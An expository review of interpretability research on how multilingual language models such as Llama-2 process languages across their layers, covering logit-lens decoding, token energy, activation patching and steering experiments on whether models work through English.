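# How language models process different languages across their layers

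## What does it mean to ask which language a layer works in?

A multilingual language model is a neural network that continues text in many languages, usually after training on far more English than any other language. The training text for Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023, was 89.70 percent English, 0.17 percent German and 0.13 percent Chinese, according to Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) in *Do Llamas Work in English?*. The corpus was so large that the Chinese portion still contained 2.6 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Llama-2 can complete a Chinese sentence. A popular explanation of how a model handles other languages, which Wendler and colleagues quote from an Estonian news report, is that it "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian."

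Between its input and output text, a model works with long lists of numbers rather than words. Whether those numbers are "in English" depends on what counts as a sign of English, and researchers have used several signs that do not always agree. The answer matters in practice because a model that works through English internally could carry English habits of grammar, metaphor or emotional tone into its responses in other languages. If models do not work this way, researchers still have to explain how they do so well in languages that were rare in their training data.

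### From text to vectors and back

A tokenizer, which developers fix before training, cuts text into tokens from a set vocabulary. Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Frequent strings get their own entries, and most tokenizers are built from largely English text, so a common English word tends to be one token while words in other languages tend to be split into several. Llama-2 has single tokens for "flower" and the Chinese "花", though it can also spell "花" as three separate bytes. Single-token words are rarer in some other languages. Wendler and colleagues started with English words that are single tokens and found that only 15 of 115 Russian counterparts and 1 of 99 Estonian counterparts were also single tokens.

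The difference adds up over longer texts. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, counted tokens in 2,009 translated sentences and found that Hindi needs 4.78 times as many as English with GPT-4's tokenizer, and 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's newer one. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports that the GPT-4o tokenizer uses 1.22 tokens per word for English and 10.87 for N'Ko, a West African language with its own script. Counts per word need some caution because languages pack different amounts into a word, and Gubler (2026), in *Tokka-Bench*, advises against comparing them across languages at all. Comparing translated sentences avoids most of this problem. English words can also be split into several tokens. In an example from Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, the name "Layla" enters the model as "L", "ay" and "la".

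Each token then becomes a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2. A stack of layers revises this vector, 32 of them in the same model. No layer replaces the vector outright. It computes a correction and adds it:

hⱼ = hⱼ₋₁ + fⱼ

Here hⱼ is the vector at one token position after layer j, and fⱼ is the correction that layer j computes from the previous layer's vectors at that position and all earlier ones. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. Each position has its own, but the model predicts the next token from the final position of the prompt, the *last-token position*, so most experiments examine the vector there.

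To turn the final vector into a prediction, the model multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a matrix U with one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token:

p = softmax(U · norm(h))

The norm step rescales the vector to a standard size. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, which gives probabilities that add up to one.

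The formula can also be applied to h from an earlier layer, because the vector has the same number of entries at every layer. For example, one can take the vector from layer 16, apply the same U and see which tokens the model would predict if it stopped there. This method is called the *logit lens*, and a pseudonymous blogger introduced it in 2020. But training fits only the final vector to U. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for two model families, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the method seems to work, the directions that represent a given feature may change from layer to layer.

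The remedy in that paper, the *tuned lens*, adds a trained correction for each layer, fitted to reproduce the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it in their search for hidden English, because a lens that has learned to output the final Chinese word will do so even when the layer's state is English.

Models also differ in their number of layers. Layer 16 is halfway through the smallest Llama-2 but only a fifth of the way through the largest, which has 80 layers. To compare layers across models, this report uses *relative depth*, the layer index divided by the number of layers. A layer is early if its relative depth is below 0.25, middle from 0.25 up to 0.75, and late from 0.75 on. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) uses the same cut-offs.

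### Four kinds of evidence

*Decoding* means applying one of the lenses to an intermediate vector and identifying which language the resulting tokens belong to. Identifying the language requires care because a token such as "an" is common in English, French and German. A clear result shows that the vector already favours certain output words, but not that any later layer depends on them. Decoding also misses any information in the vector that has no bearing on the next token.

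With *geometry*, the researcher collects vectors from texts in known languages and measures where a new vector lies among them, without using the output vocabulary. Bayazit and colleagues fit a probability distribution to each language's vectors at each layer and compute which language a new vector most probably belongs to. Researchers can also train a classifier, and *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that a linear one identifies the language with over 99 percent accuracy from layer 14, in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, onward. These results show that the vectors differ by language, but the difference may partly reflect script or topic, and the model may not use it. Course notes from the Bau Lab, a university group that studies the internals of neural networks, give the same warning about trained classifiers in general.

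In *activation patching*, a researcher copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another and observes how the output changes. Mehta and colleagues take the vector at a fragment of a split word, put it in place of a blank in a prompt that asks for repetition, and check whether the model writes out the whole word. If it does, the vector carried the word in a form that the model can use. Patching does not show which part of the vector caused the output, or whether the model does the same in ordinary runs.

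Similar interventions can support claims that languages share mechanisms, without reference to English. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) tested three grammatical phenomena, including subject-verb agreement, in fifteen languages and four models. In each case, the models reused mechanisms across languages, and did so more readily between languages with similar structures.

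*Sparse features* come from a second network, a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, which learns to express the language model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction, or feature, is active on few inputs and often has a readable meaning. If the same feature is active for a sentence and its translation, that is good evidence of shared content. However, the features only approximate the model's activity, and people supply their labels. Testing whether an active feature affects the output requires switching it off and checking whether the output changes.

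A toy model shows how these kinds of evidence can disagree. Suppose vectors have three entries and the vocabulary has two tokens: "flower", with the row (3, 0, 0) in U, and "花", with the row (2, 1, 0). Suppose also that the vector in a middle layer is (1, 0, 5). Leaving normalization aside, the scores are 3 and 2, and softmax gives "flower" 73 percent, so the vector decodes as English. The third entry, 5, is the largest but adds nothing to either score. If this entry is large whenever the prompt is Chinese, a classifier would use it to label the vector Chinese.

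Suppose a later layer responds to the 5 by adding (0, 4, 0). The scores become 3 and 6, and the model outputs "花" with 95 percent probability. If a researcher had patched in a 0 in place of the 5, the later layer would have added nothing and the output would have stayed "flower". So English was decodable, although the vector lay among the Chinese ones and no layer used the English word. The language of the answer depended on an entry that the lens does not read.

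In a real model such as Llama-2, no direction is wholly invisible to U, but Wendler and colleagues found that the token rows fill the space very unevenly, so some directions affect decoding much more than others. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that a state can be close to one language's cluster without decoding as that language, and can decode as a language without being close to its cluster. They therefore treat the *latent language*, the language a probe assigns to an intermediate state, as an estimate of something that nobody observes directly.

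### From mBERT to the three-part layout

Researchers asked about shared layers before models like Llama existed. They usually studied mBERT, a 12-layer model that Google trained on the Wikipedias of 104 languages. mBERT is an encoder, which means it takes in a whole sentence at once, and it learns by filling in masked words.

In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) ran 5,000 pairs of translated sentences through the model and averaged each sentence's vectors at every layer. They computed the average offset from English to German, added it to each English vector, and looked for the nearest German sentence. This was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. The two languages thus occupied separate regions with a similar internal arrangement. Accuracy fell again in the last few layers, and Pires and colleagues suggested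 that the model needs language-specific information there to fill in the missing word.

In *First Align, then Predict*, Muller, Elazar and colleagues (2021) replaced the trained weights of two layers at a time with random ones, trained the model on a task in one language, and tested it in others. When they randomized layers 1 and 2 and trained the model on English, grammatical parsing scores fell by 0.96 points in English and by an average of 15.77 points in the other languages. The drop was much smaller when the test text was in English but on a different subject, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain it. When they randomized the top two layers instead, the average for the other languages rose by a point. They concluded that the lower layers align the languages and that the upper layers then work on the task largely independently of language.

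This is the origin of the idea that language-specific early layers give way to more neutral ones, though the evidence was always more mixed. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019), in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?*, could split mBERT's representations into a neutral and a language-specific component, so both were present together. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020) found representations that cluster by language when the model supplies a translation. Even in this small model, the depth at which languages looked most alike varied with the method. Muller and colleagues measured the greatest similarity between translated sentences at layer 5, whereas *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022), which matched individual words, got its best results around layers 8 to 10.

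Llama and GPT are decoders, which read from left to right and write the next token. A decoder has to produce a word in a particular language, so it cannot stop at a neutral representation. *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models* (Kojima, Okimura and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a final step to the encoder picture. In its interpretation, the first few layers convert the words of each language into meanings, the middle layers work on those meanings, and the last few convert the result back into the target language. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes much the same layout. In general theories of depth, which also apply to English text, early layers similarly assemble tokens into words (detokenization) and late layers turn a result back into tokens (retokenization).

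### Three accounts of the middle layers

The dispute is mostly about the middle layers. According to the *translation* account, the model turns the input into English words, works on them as it would on an English prompt, and translates the answer back, using English as a *pivot language*. If this is right, later layers should depend on English words in the middle layers, and distinctions that English lacks should tend to disappear there. For example, French has *fleuve* for a river that reaches the sea and *rivière* for one that joins another river, and a model that kept only the word "river" could not choose between them.

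The *shared-concept* account holds that the middle layers represent meanings, rather than English words as in the translation account. A *shared concept representation* is a state that stands for a meaning and works the same way whichever language expressed it. On this account, the logit lens shows English words because training on so much English has left these representations closer to English tokens than to tokens of other languages. Wendler and colleagues favoured this account after decoding the layers of Llama-2.

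Another possibility is that the English comes from the logit lens itself. The lens passes every vector through U, which was learned mostly from English text, so English words may rank highest even when the vector has no special tie to English. If this *probe* account is right, a different probe on the same vectors should find much less English. The account can be partly true alongside the shared-concept one, since a lens can exaggerate a real bias.

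Published summaries often blur these accounts. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) says the Llama-2 study showed that English is an internal pivot language, but Wendler and colleagues accepted the word "pivot" only in a semantic sense, for concepts that lean towards English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) calls the shared representation itself a "pivot language", which makes the translation account and its main rival sound like the same claim. The term is clearer when it refers only to a language into which the model translates internally before it answers.

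## What do the intermediate layers of Llama decode to?

To look for English in the intermediate layers, Wendler and colleagues needed prompts whose next token is obvious in advance and belongs to only one language. Ordinary text rarely provides such prompts, so they wrote three simple tasks and ran them through all three sizes of Llama-2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, with 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively). They applied the logit lens to the last-token position after every layer.

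### Prompts with one right answer

In the translation task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word for the model to translate. The last line might be *Français: "fleur" - 中文: "*, where 中文 means "Chinese", and the model should complete it with 花, "flower". Other versions of the task translate from German or Russian. The repetition task has the same format, but each Chinese word is paired with itself, so the model only has to copy the last word.

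The cloze task is slightly harder. The model has to name something from a description, for example a thing that people often give as a gift and that grows in gardens. Wendler and colleagues had GPT-4 write the descriptions in English, translated them with DeepL, and put two solved examples before each one.

They chose 139 words, mostly nouns, by searching Llama-2's vocabulary for Chinese words that are single tokens and whose English translations are also single tokens. Because each word is a single token, the probability of Chinese at a given layer is the probability that the lens gives to the Chinese word, such as 花, and the probability of English is the probability it gives to the translation, "flower". The two need not add up to one, because the lens also gives some probability to other tokens.

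For the other languages, the researchers used 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words. Many of these take several tokens, so the researchers added up the probabilities of every token that could begin the word. For "flower", these include "f", "fl" and "flow", with and without a space in front. This makes the measurement less exact, because a token like "f" could also begin many other words. To keep the languages apart, they dropped any word that begins with the same token as its English translation, such as the French "photographier" ("photograph").

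### From "fleur" to "花"

When the smallest model translates "fleur" into Chinese, the lens gives no sensible candidate in the first half of the layers. Later layers decode to "flower", although the prompt contains no English. By the final layer, the top candidate is the Chinese word, 花.

Averaged over 353 translation prompts, the probabilities follow the same pattern in all three models. Neither the Chinese word nor the English one has any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. Around the middle layer, the English word's probability rises sharply and then declines, while the Chinese word's grows slowly, overtakes it, and climbs steeply over the last five layers. When the model translates from French, the French word has zero probability at every layer, so the lens is not simply showing what the model has just read.

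Wendler and colleagues also tracked the *entropy* of the predictions, which measures in bits how widely the probability is spread across tokens. A prediction with an entropy of n bits is as uncertain as a choice among 2ⁿ equally likely tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the maximum is about 15 bits. In the early layers, entropy is around 14 bits, close to a blind guess. In the largest model, it falls to between 1 and 2 bits, equivalent to a choice among two to four tokens, just as the probability of English rises.

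*The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns that logit-lens readouts can be poorly calibrated in early layers, so these layers may hold information about the answer even though their readings are flat. The curves for the 70-billion-parameter model call for extra caution because *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports that the logit lens agrees less with trained lenses as models grow.

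The researchers also mapped the vectors and tokens together, placing each vector close to the tokens to which the lens assigns high probability. English tokens formed one cluster and Chinese tokens another. When the largest model translated from German to Chinese, its vectors passed through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. This suggests that the middle layers favour English tokens in general, not just the correct English word. However, the map uses the same lens probabilities as the curves, so it is not independent evidence.

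English also came first when the target language was German, French or Russian, and in Mistral-7B, a model from another company. The translation task gave the same result for Estonian, which is rare in the training text. In the Estonian cloze task, the smallest Llama-2 never output the right word, although the right answer had a little probability in the intermediate layers, where the lens decoded to English.

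The main exception is the Chinese repetition task, where the probability of the Chinese word rises together with that of the English word, or before it. Wendler and colleagues suggest that tokenization explains this. All of their Chinese words are single tokens, compared with 55 percent of the French, 43 percent of the German and 13 percent of the Russian words. A model may have less need to go through English when a language has its own token for a word.

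The Estonian results do not fit this explanation well. Almost none of the Estonian words are single tokens, yet in the repetition task Estonian overtakes English in the intermediate layers, much as Chinese does. For German, French and Russian, English still rises first in this task, though less clearly than in the other tasks. This counts against the possible explanation that the model can copy a word without working out its meaning, since those languages should then show the same pattern as Estonian.

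### How much of the vector is about words?

A vector can decode to "flower" with high probability even when it is nearly perpendicular to that token's row in U. In the largest Llama-2, the normalized vector has a length of about 90 and the average token row in U has a length of 1.52, so a token's score is roughly 137 times the cosine of the angle between the two. A cosine of 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees, gives a score of nearly 14. If every other token scored zero, softmax would give this token a probability of about 97 percent, even though its direction would account for only 1 percent of the vector's squared length.

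So the second half of the study looks at the vectors themselves. Wendler and colleagues wanted to know how much of a vector bears on the choice of the next token at all, and they defined a quantity called *token energy*, E:

E(h)² = [average of cos²(h, uₜ) over all tokens t] / [average of cos²(uₛ, uₜ) over all pairs of tokens s, t]

Here uₜ is the row of U for token t. The numerator measures how closely the vector h lines up with the token rows, and the denominator sets the scale by measuring how closely the token rows line up with one another. E is 1 if h is as close to the token rows as a typical token is, and 0 if h is at right angles to all of them, in which case nothing could be decoded from it with the lens.

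In the toy model from the previous section, the token rows were (3, 0, 0) for "flower" and (2, 1, 0) for "花", and the middle vector was (1, 0, 5). The squared cosines between the vector and the two rows are 0.038 and 0.031, which average 0.035. The four squared cosines among the rows themselves are 1, 0.8, 0.8 and 1, which average 0.9. Dividing the first average by the second gives E² = 0.038, so E is about 0.20. E is low because most of the vector's length lies in the third entry, where both rows are zero. After the later layer adds (0, 4, 0) and the output becomes "花", E rises to 0.33.

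The measured values in the largest Llama-2 happen to be close to these. For translation into Chinese, Wendler and colleagues divide the layers into three phases:

| Layers | Relative depth | Entropy | Token energy | Most probable language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | up to 0.50 | about 14 bits | about 20% | none |
| 41–70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
| 71–80 | 0.89 to 1.00 | low | rises to 30% | Chinese |

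English thus remains on top well into the late layers, which begin at layer 60 in this model.

Their argument rests on the second phase, where the lens already gives an English word high probability, but token energy is no higher than when the lens showed no clear word. Token energy rises only when Chinese becomes more probable than English. They conclude that the middle layers do not contain an English word ready for output. In their interpretation, the first phase joins word fragments and builds up features of the input. The second phase works in a "concept space", where a vector lies near all the tokens that could express a concept, in any language, but nearest to the English ones. The rest of the vector carries information such as the context and the language required for the output. In the third phase, the model picks a word in that language and discards information that is no longer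 needed.

Wendler and colleagues therefore favour the shared-concept account over internal translation.

### Does this rule out translation?

Low token energy is consistent with this interpretation, but also with others. Even the final vectors, which do lead to a Chinese word, have a token energy of only 30 percent. E² more than doubles, from 4 percent to 9 percent, but there is no obvious threshold above which a vector counts as a word. Token energy also averages over the whole vocabulary. It shows that much of the vector has little to do with the next token, but not what that part contains.

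More importantly, a model that did translate internally would not need to store the English word in a form that matches U, because only the model's last step uses U. The intermediate layers have their own weights, and early layers already assemble fragments into words in some internal format. If later layers used an English word in such a format, token energy would be low even though the model was still working from English. The lens results cannot settle this either, since decoding does not show what later layers use. Activation patching tests this more directly, and members of the same group later applied it to similar prompts.

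Another possible test uses distinctions that English lacks, like the one between *fleuve* and *rivière*. *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation* (2023) reports a trial in which GPT models translated literary passages between other languages by way of English. In some languages, a verb form shows whether the speaker is a man or a woman, but the English translation loses this information. In the paper's example, the model gave the verbs the correct gender when it received the original text along with the English translation.

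The second arrangement is closer to what could happen inside a model, because later layers can still use the vectors at earlier positions, which may contain information about the original words. A model could therefore pass through English and still get the gender right, so correct gender is weak evidence against an internal translation.

Errors are not much easier to interpret. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) reviews findings that models often give a word the sense it has in a language with more training data. For example, the German word "Angel" means a fishing rod but is spelled like the English word "angel". A model that takes it to mean a heavenly being has mistaken it for the English word rather than translated it, since a correct translation would be "fishing rod". In other errors, a model gives a word with several meanings a sense that exists in English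 but not in the target language. These errors do suggest that English influences meaning, but we would expect them whether the model translates into English or uses a concept space that leans towards English.

### What happens in whole sentences?

The prompts so far all call for a single word, usually a noun. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) had models write freely in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. They reached the stronger conclusion that models make their main choices of meaning in a representation space centred on English.

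The dataset has 72 target words, such as "animal" and "bus", with ten prompts for each word in every language. The prompts allow different continuations. For example, "She took a" could lead to "bus" or "walk". GPT-4o wrote the material and native speakers corrected it. Each model then generated 720 sentences while the researchers applied the logit lens.

In one example, Llama-3.1-70B continued a French sentence about a boat with *eau au calme du lac. Le soleil*. The lens showed the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before the French nouns appeared, but no English counterparts for *du* and *le*. In a Dutch example, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote *kweken*, the Dutch verb for "grow". The researchers take this as a sign that the model may plan words ahead in English.

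To count such cases, they gave GPT-4o each generated word, its context, and a list of the English words that the lens had decoded. GPT-4o picked the closest match and scored it from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (an exact translation). A score of 4 or 5 counted as passing through English. By this measure, between half and 70 percent of words did so on average:

| Model | Main training languages | Dutch | French | German | Mandarin | Average |
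|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 1 | 72% | 67% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 5 | 69% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8 | 51% | 57% | 58% | 55% | 55% |
| Aya-23-35B | 23 | 58% | 49% | 50% | 41% | 50% |

Nouns and verbs often passed through English in the intermediate layers, but in Aya and Llama, prepositions, determiners and conjunctions rarely did. Schut and colleagues conclude that models use English to choose the words that carry meaning, and handle grammatical words in the language of the text.

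The second half of that conclusion is less certain because it rests mainly on two of the four models. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) also provides a counterexample from a translation task, in which the combined probability of English function words rises to 0.47 at layer 22 and then falls to 0.03 by layer 33. The source text was English, though, which may have made English function words more likely.

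Models trained on more languages have lower averages, as one would expect if the English comes from training. But within a model, the languages its developers list do not consistently have lower figures than the others. Mixtral's developers list French and German but not Dutch or Mandarin, and its figures for all four are nearly the same, with German the highest. Llama's developers do not list Dutch, yet Dutch has Llama's lowest figure. Schut and colleagues also suggest that smaller models use English more because they have less room for separate representations. Aya does not fit this explanation, since it has half as many parameters as Llama and the lowest average.

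The percentages also depend on how generous the scoring is. In the instructions to GPT-4o, the Dutch *waarop* ("on which") counts as a close synonym of "how", which is enough to pass. The researchers checked 100 of the scores by hand. They could not resolve cases where a word is spelled the same in both languages, like "water" in Dutch and English, and marked these separately.

A larger limitation is that they looked only for English, so the percentages do not show how often a French or Spanish equivalent would have turned up in a German sentence. This matters for Aya in particular because Trinley, Nakai and colleagues, in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, found that a smaller version of the model draws on several related languages when it translates, rather than English alone.

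### Are English vectors better at changing the output?

Unlike the lens, *steering* changes what the model does. A researcher adds a vector v, multiplied by a number γ, to the model's state at some layer:

h ← h + γv

The vector v is the model's average vector for one set of sentences minus its average for another. For example, subtracting the average for sentences about hate from the average for sentences about love gives a vector that should push the output towards love. Schut and colleagues computed such topic vectors from sentences in each of their five languages, then added a second vector to set the output language. This let them use a topic vector from English sentences to make a model write about that topic in Dutch.

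They counted an attempt as successful if the sentence contained the target word and the model did not stutter or produce nonsense. They chose a γ of 5 for topics and 10 for languages using a small set of held-out words. They tried the topic vectors at every fifth layer and reported the best ones. Steering worked at about 20 to 40 percent of layers.

English topic vectors generally worked best, outperforming vectors from the language the model was writing in, and the choice of layer affected them least. Schut and colleagues argue that if concepts had a fully shared representation, the language of the source sentences should make no difference. They therefore reject the idea of a universal concept space and present their results as a challenge to Wendler and colleagues.

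The two positions are closer than this suggests, because a concept space that leans towards English, which Wendler and colleagues proposed, also predicts that English vectors will work better. The steering results are evidence against a perfectly neutral space, but they do not show that the model chooses an English word and then translates it. The topic vectors from different languages were also very similar, with a cosine of about 0.8, so most of what they encode does not depend on the language. The advantage of English may also be small. Schut and colleagues note that *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu et al., 2024) found English steering to be only as good as steering in the target language, or slightly better.

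English vectors could also be better for reasons that don't require the model to work in English when it writes Mandarin. In Mixtral, the English words in the dataset take 1.31 tokens on average, and the Mandarin words take 3.52. A vector may be cleaner when it comes from sentences in which the topic word is a single token. Models have also seen far more English, so they may represent English sentences more consistently.

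A further experiment by Schut and colleagues supports shared content more than translation. They prompted the models for the capital of a country in two languages and mixed the resulting vectors in different proportions:

α · h(*hoofdstad van Canada*) + (1 − α) · h(*capital of Canada*)

If each vector is the sum of a part for Ottawa and a part for the language, mixing should leave Ottawa intact and change only the language of the answer. The results roughly fit this prediction. Accuracy for a mixture generally lay between the accuracies for the two languages, so mixing did not destroy the fact. The models tended to answer in English, which the researchers see as more evidence of an English-centred space. It could equally reflect a bias towards English at the output stage, since models sometimes reply in English to prompts in other languages even without mixing.

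Some words in the dataset could help show whether the intermediate layers represent a shared concept or an English word. Under "brother", the dataset lists three Mandarin words, including 哥哥 for an older brother and 弟弟 for a younger one. As with the French words for "river", a model that passed on only the English word would lose this distinction. Schut and colleagues checked whether the target word appeared, but did not test whether the model chose the correct word for an older or younger brother.

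## Does the model hold a concept apart from its language?

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching on Llama-2-7B to find out what the later layers take from a vector, which the logit lens cannot show. All four researchers from the earlier Llama-2 study took part, and the team reused that study's translation prompts with five solved examples instead of four.

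The words came from a list of 200 things that are easy to picture. The earlier study accepted one translation per word, but this one accepted every translation in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary. It again counted any token that could begin an accepted translation. For SHOP (capitals stand for a concept in any language), the French words "commerce", "magasin" and "boutique" all count. The researchers dropped pairs of concepts whose words could begin with the same token.

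### A German "book" in a French prompt

The first experiment uses two prompts that share only their format. The source prompt asks for a translation of BOOK from German into Italian ("libro"), and the target prompt asks for a translation of LEMON from French into Chinese (柠檬). The researchers copied the source prompt's last-token vector after a given layer and used it to replace the corresponding vector in the target run. The later layers worked from the copied vector, while the vectors at all earlier positions still came from the French-Chinese prompt.

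They did this at each of the model's 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, for 200 pairs of prompts with 41 source concepts and 38 target concepts. The most probable answer changed twice:

| Layer of the patch | Relative depth | Most probable answer | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | up to 0.34 | target concept, target language | 柠檬 (Chinese "lemon") |
| 12–16 | 0.38 to 0.50 | target concept, source language | "limone" (Italian "lemon") |
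| from 16 or 17 | from about 0.50 | source concept, source language | "libro" (Italian "book") |

Up to layer 11, the patch doesn't change the answer. The copied vector doesn't yet contain anything about Italian or books that affects the output, and later layers can still get the language and the concept from earlier positions in the French-Chinese prompt.

From layer 12 the answer is in Italian, so by then the vector contains the output language, and no later layer changes it to Chinese. The concept is still LEMON because later layers copy it from the position of the French word. From about layer 16 the vector also contains the concept, and the answer is the correct one for the source prompt.

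The *onset layer*, the first layer at which patching a given kind of information changes the output, is therefore 12 for the output language and about 16 for the concept, both middle layers. Dumas and colleagues note that *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found the opposite order when models recalled facts. On similar prompts, the logit lens also starts to show English words at about layer 16, so English seems to appear at the last-token position only once the concept has arrived there.

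To check that the early layers contain nothing specific to the translation, the researchers tried source prompts that have no sensible answer. When they kept the format but used random words in random languages, patching at layers 0 to 11 still didn't lower the probability of the right answer. When they removed the examples and left only a label and an opening quotation mark, the probability began to fall at layer 4. When they kept the random examples but replaced the quotation marks with @ signs, patching lowered the probability in the first few layers but hardly at all at layers 5 to 11. Scrambling the whole prompt brought the probability close to zero.

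They infer that by about layer 5 the vector marks its position as the place for an answer, whatever symbol the prompt uses there, but does not yet specify the answer.

### Independent or entangled?

In this experiment, the source concept never appeared in the target language, which would have been "book" in Chinese. This is because the onset layer for language comes before the one for the concept, so the vector at the last-token position already contains Italian by the time it contains BOOK. This leaves two hypotheses.

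If concept and language are *independent*, the vector for a word is a sum of two parts:

z = z_C + z_ℓ

Here z_C depends only on the concept and z_ℓ only on the language, and the two lie in perpendicular sets of directions, so either can change without changing the other. The model would first work out the output language, then the concept, and its last layers would turn the concept into a word in that language.

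If concept and language are *entangled*, the model would have one representation for German "Buch" and another for French "livre", and it would translate by mapping one onto the other. With ten languages, it would need a separate procedure for each of the 90 ordered pairs, rather than the ten it would need if concept and language were independent, one for each output language.

In the next experiment, the researchers moved the patch from the end of the prompt to the word itself. They took the vector at the last token of the German word for BOOK and put it at the last token of the French word for LEMON, at one layer and every later layer. They included the later layers because the concept seems to reach the prompt's last token gradually, over roughly layers 16 to 20. The model now gave a high probability to the missing combination, "book" in Chinese, when the patch began at any layer from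 0 to 15.

A patch can thus change the concept without changing the output language, but both hypotheses predict this result. Under the entangled hypothesis, the German vector would make the model translate from German to Chinese instead of from French to Chinese.

### Averaging over five languages

To separate the hypotheses, Dumas and colleagues ran several source prompts for the same concept, each with a different pair of languages, and patched in the average of their vectors. If concept and language are independent, the average over k prompts is:

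(1/k) Σ zᵢ = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_ℓᵢ

Averaging across the prompts preserves the concept part, which is the same in every prompt, and mixes the language parts. As a toy example, suppose a vector has one entry for BOOK and one for each of five input languages. The German prompt gives (4, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0), the Dutch one gives (4, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0), and so on. The average is (4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which keeps the full value for BOOK but reduces the value for each language to a fifth.

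Entangled vectors have no common entry like the 4. Their average would blend five different codes, each at a fifth of its strength, so the model should translate it poorly.

The source prompts were for translation from German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian into Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. The target prompt was still for translation from French into Chinese. Across 200 pairs of prompts, the probability of the source concept in Chinese was higher than with a vector from a single source prompt, again for patches that began at layers 0 to 15.

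The researchers compare this to a majority vote. If the model represents the word poorly in one language, the other four can make up for it. They also averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts with different examples and found no improvement, so the gain depends on having several languages.

The improvement also appeared in Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen-1.5-7B and Aya-23-8B. But in the first experiment, the band with the target concept in the source language was weaker in Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen, which suggests that the language and the concept reach the last-token position closer together in these models.

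All of these results depend on the first token of a one-word answer, and a vector might be enough to predict that token without containing much of the concept. The researchers therefore wrote prompts that list words with short definitions and end in a word without one. They replaced the vectors at that last word, at all layers, with averaged vectors for another concept and let the model write the definition. A separate language model then scored how close this definition was in meaning to BabelNet's definitions of the other concept.

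In English, French and Chinese, the definitions scored about as well as, or better than, those the model wrote when given the word itself. Definitions from averaged vectors scored slightly higher than those from single-language vectors. Vectors from translation prompts and from other definition prompts gave similar results, so the model seems to build a similar representation for both tasks. The score is rough, since a vague definition on the right subject can also score fairly well, but a model could not produce even a vague definition from an incoherent blend of vectors.

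### Moving the concept and the language separately

A second group has since produced the missing combination at the last-token position too. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) patched the output of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one position to another. They looked for heads that copy whole words, which they call *concept induction heads*. If the model is about to write "waxwing", which it splits into "w", "ax" and "wing", a head that raises the probability of "ax" before the model has written "w" is probably carrying the word as a unit.

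When they switched these heads off in Llama-2-7B, the model got worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but could still copy strings of random tokens. They then used the data from Dumas and colleagues and copied the output of the top 80 such heads from a Spanish-Italian prompt into a Japanese-Chinese one. The model answered in Chinese with the word from the first prompt. Copying the whole vector at that position could not produce this result, because the vector carried the language along with the concept.

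Feucht and colleagues found the reverse with another set of heads, called function-vector heads, which carry information about the task. When they copied the output of these heads from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one, the model still translated the same word, but into English instead of Russian.

This is good evidence for independence because it changes each part without changing the other and involves no averaging. The separation is imperfect, though. In both Llama models studied, the highest-scoring head for concepts was also the highest-scoring function-vector head. The researchers also caution that the representations are probably biased towards English, even though they can be used in several languages.

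### What could an average hide?

One weakness of the averaging experiment is that Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average came from the Chinese word for BOOK. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) removed this overlap by excluding English and both languages of the target prompt from their averages. For a French-to-English prompt, for example, they averaged over all 42 ordered pairs of seven other languages.

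They ran the test on EuroLLM-1.7B, a model trained mainly on European languages, at 26 points during its training. They used 256 pairs of concepts drawn from 398 nouns with human translations, and counted an answer as correct only if the whole word was right, since "organ" and "organizer" can begin with the same token. From early in training, the model translated the averaged vectors at least as well as the actual word for most language pairs. The original experiment's result therefore does not depend on the Chinese word.

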